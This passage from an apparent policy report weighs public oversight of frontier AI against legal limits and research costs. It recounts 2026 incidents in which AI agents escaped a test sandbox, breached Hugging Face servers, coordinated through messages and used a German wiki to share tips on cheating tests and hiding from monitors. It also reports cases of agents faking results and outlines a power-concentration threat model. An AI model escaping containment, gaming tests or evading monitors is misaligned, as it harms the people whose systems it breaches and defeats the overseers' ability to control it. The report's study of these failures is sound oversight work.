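A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend in court. In the 1990s, American courts began to treat source code as protected speech when researchers challenged export controls on encryption software. One appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning may not extend to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation.

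In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government relied on a statute that restricts information about nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. It dropped the case after others published similar information. Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI.

A limit on training runs would be easier to defend than a limit on publishing because it would regulate a company's conduct. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct that includes some expression if the regulation serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary. A company could reply that training a model is a way of creating information, which the Court has also protected. The government's case would be stronger if it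 limited runs because of a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, than if it objected to the ideas a model might express.

#### Trade secrets and searches

Trade secrets can count as property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it makes them public. The main case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that the agency could owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for data the company submitted later, when the law already allowed disclosure. But advance warning does not always make disclosure lawful. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public.

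These cases limit a state's power to require publication much more than its power to require confidential reporting. A state can usually require information about a dangerous product and keep it secret, as California, New York and Illinois do with summaries of internal risk. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the removal as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

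Unannounced inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Officials normally need a warrant or must let the company challenge their demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but never for AI. Congress could still authorise inspections of AI companies if it required a warrant or allowed such a challenge.

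#### Conflicts between federal and state law

The states also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted all three state laws without replacing them, the United States would have no law written specifically to make frontier developers report on their internal use of AI.

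## What has followed from the lack of public oversight?

Two events in 2026 showed the effects of these gaps. In April, Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned the country's biggest banks. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's computers during an internal test, and no American law required OpenAI to report it. Other consequences are still only feared: defenders may have too little time to prepare for new dangers, researchers may stop understanding the models they build, and one company may become too powerful.

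### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

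Most of the timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios adds the alert of 27 June. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent leaves messages for other agents and reaches the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
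| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they let the test continue | On-call staff |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after an outage, makes repairs and lets testing resume | Security leaders, who do not grasp what the messages mean |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in | The public, but not who did it |
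| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data | OpenAI still does not know |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | Everyone |

Much of the failure was organisational. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version of the software on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

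A reporting law might not have prevented the intrusion. Even if the 27 June alert had counted as a reportable incident, California's 15-day limit would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, a day after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents ran that code. Officials would still have had to recognise the danger, and OpenAI's own staff had just decided that the test could continue. An inspector who asked beforehand which tests ran without monitoring might have helped more.

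### Who had to be told?

The Institute for Progress concluded in August that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The New York law was also not yet in force. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that nobody had died and that California's law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

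An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement, and the president's science adviser received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. But the public could not find out which agencies had known about the incident or when. Two days after the announcement, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had reported the incident, and the FBI declined to comment.

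European officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about incidents before disclosing them publicly, The Financial Express reports. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to. It has signed the EU's code of practice, which covers serious breaches by unreleased models. But TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's own reporting duty applies only once a model is on the market. The main model never was, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and was due for general release on 9 July, so the duty may have covered some of what happened. Even if it did, the European Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August.

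### OpenAI's response and the outside review

OpenAI shut down the prototype, paused one stage of training on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures delayed its research, and no law required them.

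METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. METR praised OpenAI for supplying around 1,300 records of the agents' work. But OpenAI had limited the review to 7–13 July, so the analysis did not cover a separate break-in, in which agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July.

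Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the reviewers also had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that groups like METR must worry about losing access if they press a company too hard. That worry does not make the reviewers' findings wrong, but OpenAI chose which questions they could ask.

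### The German wiki

OpenAI handled another incident differently. For about two months in the spring, its agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept the matter quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after their story appeared in September.

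Nolan reports that two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it had received it. In its defence, OpenAI said, correctly, that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Axios reports that the White House's unpublished August framework for reviewing models did not supply one.

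The wiki case is stronger evidence for public oversight than the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and announced the break-in, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret. The wiki case involved no large victim with a security team to do the same. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm there, but their behaviour closely resembled what happened at Hugging Face, and other developers could have learned from it.

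Similar incidents are fairly common. Anthropic said that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. When The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. The true number is unknown because most cases become public only if a company or a victim chooses to reveal them.

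### Claude Mythos and the governments

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The company reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations that run important infrastructure, and it committed $100 million to help them repair their systems.

Governments seemed to be caught off guard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) describes how finance officials at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings a week later had many questions and few answers. The European Commission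 did not confirm an agreement on access to the model until 1 June, almost eight weeks after the announcement, according to PPC Land.

US officials may have been only partly surprised. Hoodline (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic was in talks with them, though it is unclear what they knew before April. Under President Biden's 2023 order, Anthropic would probably have had to report the training run and its safety tests in advance. That would have given officials some warning, but the size of a training run does not show how well the resulting model can hack.

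The larger problem was that Anthropic made the decision alone. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have stopped a wide release. Even with Anthropic's restraint, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model within weeks.

Federal policy then changed, though people disagree about how much. President Trump, who had revoked the Biden order, created the voluntary 30-day review on 2 June. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* describes this as a fundamental change, while CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as a weak measure that technology executives helped soften. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a stricter version in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness.

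The text of the order supports CSIS's view, but officials' actions over the next month support Scientific American's. They forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay another. Mythos made the government much more willing to intervene, but no law set out what companies should expect.

### Less time to prepare defences

The first fear is that automated research will produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. Suppose a new model finds flaws in common software. Defenders with early access need four months to repair them, and criminals get a comparable model after six months, so the defenders finish with two months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed and criminals catch up in three months, but repairs still take four, the criminals have a month to attack.

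The argument has three premises: automation makes AI progress much faster, some new abilities help attackers before they help defenders, and defenders cannot speed up to match. When IFP reviewed the evidence in August, Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had accelerated, but Epoch AI's independent tests did not. METR's later estimate strengthens the first premise, at least for Anthropic.

The third premise is the weakest for software, because the same models can find and repair flaws. Mythos found critical flaws in internet infrastructure that human programmers had missed for years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The premise is more convincing for biology, because even with a perfect AI model, people could not manufacture and distribute a vaccine overnight.

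Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to use an American company's model against the intruders, but the model's restrictions on hacking hampered the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

### Weaker human understanding

Another fear is that people will lose track of how new models work. As AI does more of the research, people check less of it. They may then miss a fault in one model, and that model may help build the next. If companies improve their models faster than their methods of supervision, each generation becomes harder to control than the last.

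OpenAI found only in retrospect that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which may have contributed to the July incident. The written reasoning of its next major model, Astra, also reveals much less about possible misconduct, according to Nolan. Companies rely heavily on reading that reasoning, so this makes supervision harder whether or not AI did the research.

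The weakest premise is that supervision has to fall behind. Companies can use AI to supervise AI, and OpenAI's monitoring software detected the July misconduct when OpenAI finally applied it. The incident is therefore better evidence that a company may neglect supervision under pressure than that supervision is impossible. But it doesn't prove that supervision can keep up, because by the time OpenAI applied the software, it had improved it and knew what to look for.

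### Power concentrated in one company

A company whose internal models were far better than any public model could become dangerously powerful. The argument goes as follows:

1. A company automates much of its research, and its models begin to improve faster than its rivals' models.
2. It keeps the best models for its own use.
3. The gap grows until the company can do things that nobody else can match or defend against, for example in business, hacking or political persuasion.
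4. Outsiders cannot see the internal models, so they do not respond in time.
5. The people who control the company use this advantage for themselves.

Companies already keep their best models to themselves for months. Even if these delays get no longer, the gap in ability between internal and public models grows when progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, a three-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a six-month delay would have at the old pace.

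The argument is weakest at step 3, because a better model does not automatically give a company power. The company still needs chips, electricity and customers, and it earns nothing from customers who cannot use its best model. Rivals may be only a few months behind. Governments also have much more direct power than AI companies, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June showed. IFP calls the risk speculative but notes that many companies have sought power over others and used it to cause harm.

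Public oversight would make the most difference at step 4, because a government can use its powers against a company only if it knows it needs to. Just Security adds that the US government has come to depend on Anthropic while openly at odds with it. But oversight can also concentrate power. An office that controlled which companies could train advanced models might favour its allies or keep the best models for the state, and IFP warns against creating an agency that others could misuse in this way.

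### The 2026 results in mathematics

The strongest argument for leaving companies alone is what their research has produced. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In October, for example, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

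SB 53 had been in force since January, so these results did not depend on a complete absence of rules. A duty to report incidents or disclose computing budgets would not have prevented the proofs. Requiring permission for each large training run might have delayed the models that found them, and banning large runs might have prevented some of the results.

OpenAI's pause gives a rough idea of how much a short delay holds back research. The company stopped some of its training in the summer and still released the Yang–Mills proof in October. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have discovered without the pause. The proof also relied on published work by human mathematicians and physicists, which an outside committee said OpenAI had not properly credited. So open academic research contributed to the result, as did the freedom of private companies.

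Mathematics is also an unusually safe subject, because a computer can check a proof and a wrong proof harms nobody. But companies produce general models, and one that can solve hard mathematical problems may also be good at finding flaws in software. Oversight of a model's hacking ability could therefore also affect its mathematical work.

### Are liability, reputation and investors enough?

Opponents of new rules often argue that companies already have strong reasons to be careful, because they can lose lawsuits, customers and investors. The events of 2026 give this argument some support, but not enough to establish it.

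Liability has so far led to investigations but not penalties. Hugging Face's chief executive said that OpenAI had meant no harm, and the two companies agreed to cooperate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that this left open who would pay next time. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California sent one about ten weeks after the disclosure. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that developers are responsible for cyberattacks by their models, even during testing.

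Florida went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). These cases may make companies more careful in future, but the threat of liability did not prevent the July incident.

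Liability can also encourage secrecy. The blogger Willison quotes four Reuters sources who said some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet about the wiki. Badly designed regulation could have the same effect. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), the researcher Laseter warns that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave the government knowing less.

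Concern for reputation worked well as a check once the public knew what had happened. Under pressure from researchers and executives, OpenAI published a detailed report on Hugging Face and changed its procedures. In the wiki case, however, concern for its reputation gave OpenAI a reason to stay silent.

Investors have helped make information public, such as Anthropic's statement in its share-sale filings that it had met its own threshold for automated research. But their interests differ from the public's, because investors can lose only what they put in. OpenAI's account of its pause does not mention investors.

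### The record of voluntary restraint

Companies have sometimes held back when no law required it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and OpenAI paused training and delayed Astra after the July incident. Both decisions cost money and are good evidence that the companies' leaders take some dangers seriously.

But each company also decided when to stop holding back. OpenAI was still delaying Astra on 26 August and was rolling it out by 7 September, although its researchers had warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but outsiders had no power to check them before the release.

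Promises about future restraint have held up less well. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. This is to be expected given the race described earlier, since a promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is far off but much harder to keep when the danger is close and rivals are still working.

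Many of the companies' own staff seem to agree that promises are not enough. Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that laboratories running unsafe experiments should shut down. No American regulator has clear legal authority to order a slowdown or a shutdown.

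## How far has oversight slowed research in other fields?

Opponents of oversight often argue that it would slow discovery, and it has slowed research in other fields, sometimes by years. The delay is hard to measure because nobody can observe the research that would have happened without the rules. The best-documented cases are genetic engineering, new drugs, small French firms, mobile apps and university science. In genetic engineering and drug approval, much of the delay came from how officials administered the rules rather than from the standards themselves.

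### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene and urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Mertz gave up the experiment, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Two years later another of Berg's students helped copy frog genes in bacteria, which made the dangers and the commercial uses seem much closer.

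In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers to pause two kinds of experiment. One added drug-resistance genes to bacteria that did not already have them. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under strict rules.

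The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the Asilomar rules into guidelines in June 1976. These assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving). Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

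The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research at first bound only scientists with NIH money, and later also those funded by other federal agencies. Most companies chose to follow the guidelines, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, some of which would have covered industry, but none passed.

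Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. Even as director of NIH, he could not get a new version into force until January 1979. The first version had no procedure for changing the rules. Staff could not make even small adjustments, and researchers needed NIH approval for every change to a project. As evidence grew that the work was safe, NIH relaxed the rules in stages. In 1981 it exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of studies.

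#### How long was the delay?

Nobody measured the delay, so the estimates come from people who took part. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee that oversaw the rules, put it at "2 or 3 years at the most" in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The biologist James Watson, who campaigned against the rules, recalls in the interview *Dangers in the lab?* that scientists waited four years before they could work on cancer viruses and two years for other experiments.

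The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since Watson's four years apply only to the most restricted work. But both are recollections by people who took sides in the argument. There is also no good comparison, because other industrial countries had their own rules and relaxed them at about the same time.

Research might still have been restricted without the guidelines. By 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were weakening, and campaigners in several cities were seeking local restrictions or bans. Fredrickson thought that the guidelines protected scientists' freedom to continue. He also noted that by limiting experiments, the rules made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were, a drawback that counting lost years leaves out.

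#### What companies did

The guidelines changed the direction of commercial research as well as its speed. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), co-founded Genentech in 1976 and wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer instead paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which avoided the guidelines because it contained no unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA. Genentech announced its first human hormone made this way in December 1977 and cloned its insulin gene in September 1978, while the original guidelines were still in force. Yi describes the resulting patents as fundamental to the biotechnology industry. Because the guidelines restricted cloning the natural gene but made building an artificial one more attractive, it is unclear whether they delayed insulin.

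Commercial pressure also weakened compliance. A researcher in another UCSF laboratory used a plasmid that he believed NIH had cleared, not knowing it still needed a separate certificate. After his colleagues discovered the breach, they kept working with the bacteria for about a month before stopping, and eventually destroyed them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

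NIH could punish scientists by cutting their grants, but it could not do this to companies that had none. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised genetic treatment on two patients in 1980, he lost some of his funding and had trouble getting more for three years.

### Pathogen research without federal money

American policy on the most dangerous biology still works mainly through public funding. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* banned federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could seriously damage society. An independent body reviews any project that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it. The review should take no more than 90 days where practicable,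 or 30 in urgent cases.

Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also report each year on dangerous research they fund from other sources. The government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent procedures, although those that refuse may find it harder to get federal funding later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping this research nationwide would require a new statute. Separate regulations on listed pathogens and toxins remain in force, but they do not generally ban the research.

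The 2026 policy does not cover research without federal funding, and neither did earlier policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The president's 2025 order on biological research called for a strategy to govern such research, and the 2026 policy leaves that work to a group of federal agencies.

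It is too early to measure the harm from restricting research on dangerous pathogens. Infectious disease experts fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Some of the delay comes from setting up the system, because projects that might count as dangerous stay suspended until the review process is ready and agencies issue their guidance, which is due by January 2027. A harmless project can therefore lose months before anyone reviews it.

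The policy treats computer work more leniently. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent.

### New drugs

Drug companies, unlike the early genetic engineers, had to accept oversight. In 1962 Congress required them to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked before they sold it. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. Legislators also wanted to stop people from wasting money on drugs that worked less well than their makers claimed.

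The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of what this cost. He compared the number of new drugs introduced each year after 1962 with the number that a statistical model predicted without the new law. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, from a website critical of the agency, gives his figures:

- Before 1962, companies introduced an average of 40 new drugs a year.
- The model predicted 41 a year afterwards.
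- The actual average was 16, or 61% below the prediction.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the value of the drugs that the law kept off the market with the money that patients saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the loss was much larger than the savings, and that the law had the same net effect as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs on the market had fallen.

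Drugs also became slower and more expensive to develop. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Development time rose from a couple of years to most of a decade. Inflation explains only a small part of the rise in cost, since American consumer prices roughly doubled over the period.

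The main objection to Peltzman's estimate is that the number of new drugs might have fallen anyway. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, and companies may have tested drugs more carefully after thalidomide even without a new law. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which did not adopt the 1962 amendments. Drug research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was smaller in Britain. This suggests that the law caused only part of the American decline, so Peltzman's estimate of 61% is probably too high.

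Counting new drugs gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a cure. Peltzman used expert ratings to allow for this, but such ratings involve judgement. According to a 1977 essay republished by the Cato Institute, policymakers and other specialists gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to measure the costs of drug regulation. The essay also acknowledges that nobody can know a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and that people disagree about how to value them.

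#### User fees

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Typical approval times fell from around two years to around one by the end of the decade, even though companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective. This is good evidence that a shortage of reviewers had caused much of the wait.

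The fees may not be the only reason reviews became faster, because the FDA had already been trying to speed them up, particularly for AIDS drugs. Deadlines can also push reviewers to decide before they are ready. And faster review did not shorten clinical trials, which take up most of the time between discovering a drug and selling it.

Looser rules do not always produce more innovation. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines 2017 rule changes that made it easier to manufacture generic drugs, the cheaper copies of existing medicines. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that the changes also discouraged new drug development, though consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost. It finds much larger net benefits from the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

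### French firms with almost 50 employees

General business rules can affect research even when legislators did not have research in mind. In France, many labour regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of French firms that innovated dropped sharply just below that threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than other firms did.

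Suppose a firm has 48 employees, and a small improvement to its product would earn it an extra €100,000 a year but require hiring four more people. If the legal duties that begin at 50 employees cost €120,000 a year, the firm is better off without the improvement. An invention worth €2 million a year would still be well worth pursuing.

The French evidence fits this pattern. Aghion and colleagues found that the regulations reduced incremental innovation (improvements to existing technology) but probably not radical innovation. They judged how radical each patent was by the novelty of its text and how often later patents cited it. A Cato Institute research brief on the same work explains that a firm that expects to pay the regulatory costs anyway will aim for a breakthrough large enough to justify them. The regulations also favoured inventions that replace workers with machines.

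The working-paper version estimates that the regulations reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4% and welfare by the equivalent of 2.2% of consumption. About four-fifths of the loss came from individual firms innovating less. The drop near the threshold is convincing, because firms with 45 and 55 employees are otherwise similar. The national figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how firms of all sizes behave, and because patents miss innovations that firms keep secret.

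Most frontier AI developers would not respond this way. The leading companies have revenue far above the $500 million at which California's heaviest duties begin, and they cannot realistically shrink to avoid those duties. A growing start-up might delay a product or merger that would push it over the threshold, but only if the duties would cost it more than it would gain from going ahead.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

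The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave Europeans more control over their personal data. It covers private companies of every size, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

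In a model of the app market built to estimate the long-run effect, total app use and the benefit consumers get from apps are both about a third lower with the GDPR than without it. The fall in new apps matters because developers rarely know in advance which app will succeed, so if half as many people try, some successes will be lost too.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the paper left out an important variable and had no control group of similar apps that the GDPR did not affect. Without a control group, the paper attributes to the GDPR the effects of anything else that happened to the Play Store around May 2018, such as a decision by Google to remove poor-quality apps. The researchers therefore think it overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR. Their objection is strongest against the claim that a third of apps left.

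Even a correct estimate would be weak evidence about research. Developers may have withdrawn many apps that hardly anyone used, and an app can disappear without any loss of new knowledge. The study is better evidence that a broad law can discourage small developers, who must spread the cost of legal advice over fewer customers.

### Paperwork in university science

Scientists with public grants answer to many agencies and offices, each of which checks how they spend public money and whether they follow its rules. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and the agencies that fund them, has surveyed grant holders several times about the work this creates.

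In surveys from the mid-2000s and 2012, scientists said that requirements took up 42.3% of their federally funded research time, according to the National Academies. Licitra reports in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* that a later survey of more than 11,000 researchers again found a share above 40%. The total comes from many small tasks rather than a few very demanding ones.

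These figures probably exaggerate the burden. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that 6,081 of the 23,325 people invited to the first survey replied, a rate of 26%. The Federal Demonstration Partnership reported the same rate for 2012. People who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer. If the 26% who replied spent 42% of their time on requirements and everyone else spent 30%, the true average would be about 33%. Respondents also estimated their time from memory.

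Abolishing the requirements would not give scientists all of this time back either. Buck, writing for the Good Science Project, reports that the most common burdens in 2012 involved project finances, staff, and records of how people divided their effort. A laboratory has to hire people and manage a budget under any system. Safety reviews account for only part of the 42%.

### What will AI laws cost?

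Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, so estimates of their cost are largely forecasts, and the forecaster's interests can affect them. A company that opposes a law has reason to count safety staff it would employ anyway, while a legislator who supports it has reason to count only the extra paperwork.

To compare roughly what is at stake for companies of different sizes, suppose a developer needs 50 extra employees to comply, at $400,000 each.

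- The cost is 50 × $400,000 = $20 million a year.
- For OpenAI, that would equal 0.4% of the roughly $5 billion that it spent on research computing in 2024.
- For a company with revenue of $500 million, just at the California threshold, it would equal 4% of revenue.

Waiting for a review could cost a company far more than the paperwork. If a review stopped all research for 30 days, a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget would leave about $410 million of computing unused ($5 billion × 30/365), which is 20 times the assumed staff cost. None of the American frontier laws imposes such a wait, and most internal research could continue during the 2026 delays to model releases. Anyone estimating how much a proposed rule would slow research should therefore first check whether work must stop while officials decide.

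### What causes delay?

Reviewing every case causes long waits if an office has too few staff. Suppose an office receives ten applications a month and can finish eight. The backlog grows by two a month, so after a year 24 applications are waiting and a new one will wait three months before anyone opens it. The office could hire more reviewers, as the FDA did after 1992, or stop reviewing routine work, as NIH did when it exempted the standard strain of *E. coli*. If 80% of the applications were routine, the same office would receive only two a month and could start on them at once.

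The same could happen in AI. If Congress required CAISI, the federal testing centre, to approve every large experiment without increasing its small budget, companies would probably wait a long time for reasons unrelated to danger.

Unclear criteria cause a different kind of delay, because researchers must ask for advice, guess or stop. The UCSF researcher mistook an approved plasmid for a certified one, and his colleagues lost their results. The 2026 pathogen policy may create similar problems, since it relies on scientists to judge whether their work "could result in significant negative societal consequences." A precise threshold avoids this uncertainty, but it can also encourage companies to stay just below it, as French firms have done.

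Rules that officials cannot easily change can slow research long after the reason for them has gone. NIH took two and a half years to replace the first version of its guidelines. From 1979 the guidelines had a fixed procedure for changes, under which officials published each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. NIH then issued three complete revisions between January 1980 and July 1981.

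Central approval also adds to the wait. Scientists had insisted on it because they did not want committees at their own universities to second-guess their experiments. Fredrickson came to think that institutions should make more of the decisions. Internal review would be riskier in an AI company, where committee members may depend on the success of the project they are reviewing.

### How similar are these cases to AI research?

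| Case | Similar to frontier AI research | Different from frontier AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The research itself might be dangerous, and companies were racing to use it | Public money paid for most of it, so officials could withhold grants |
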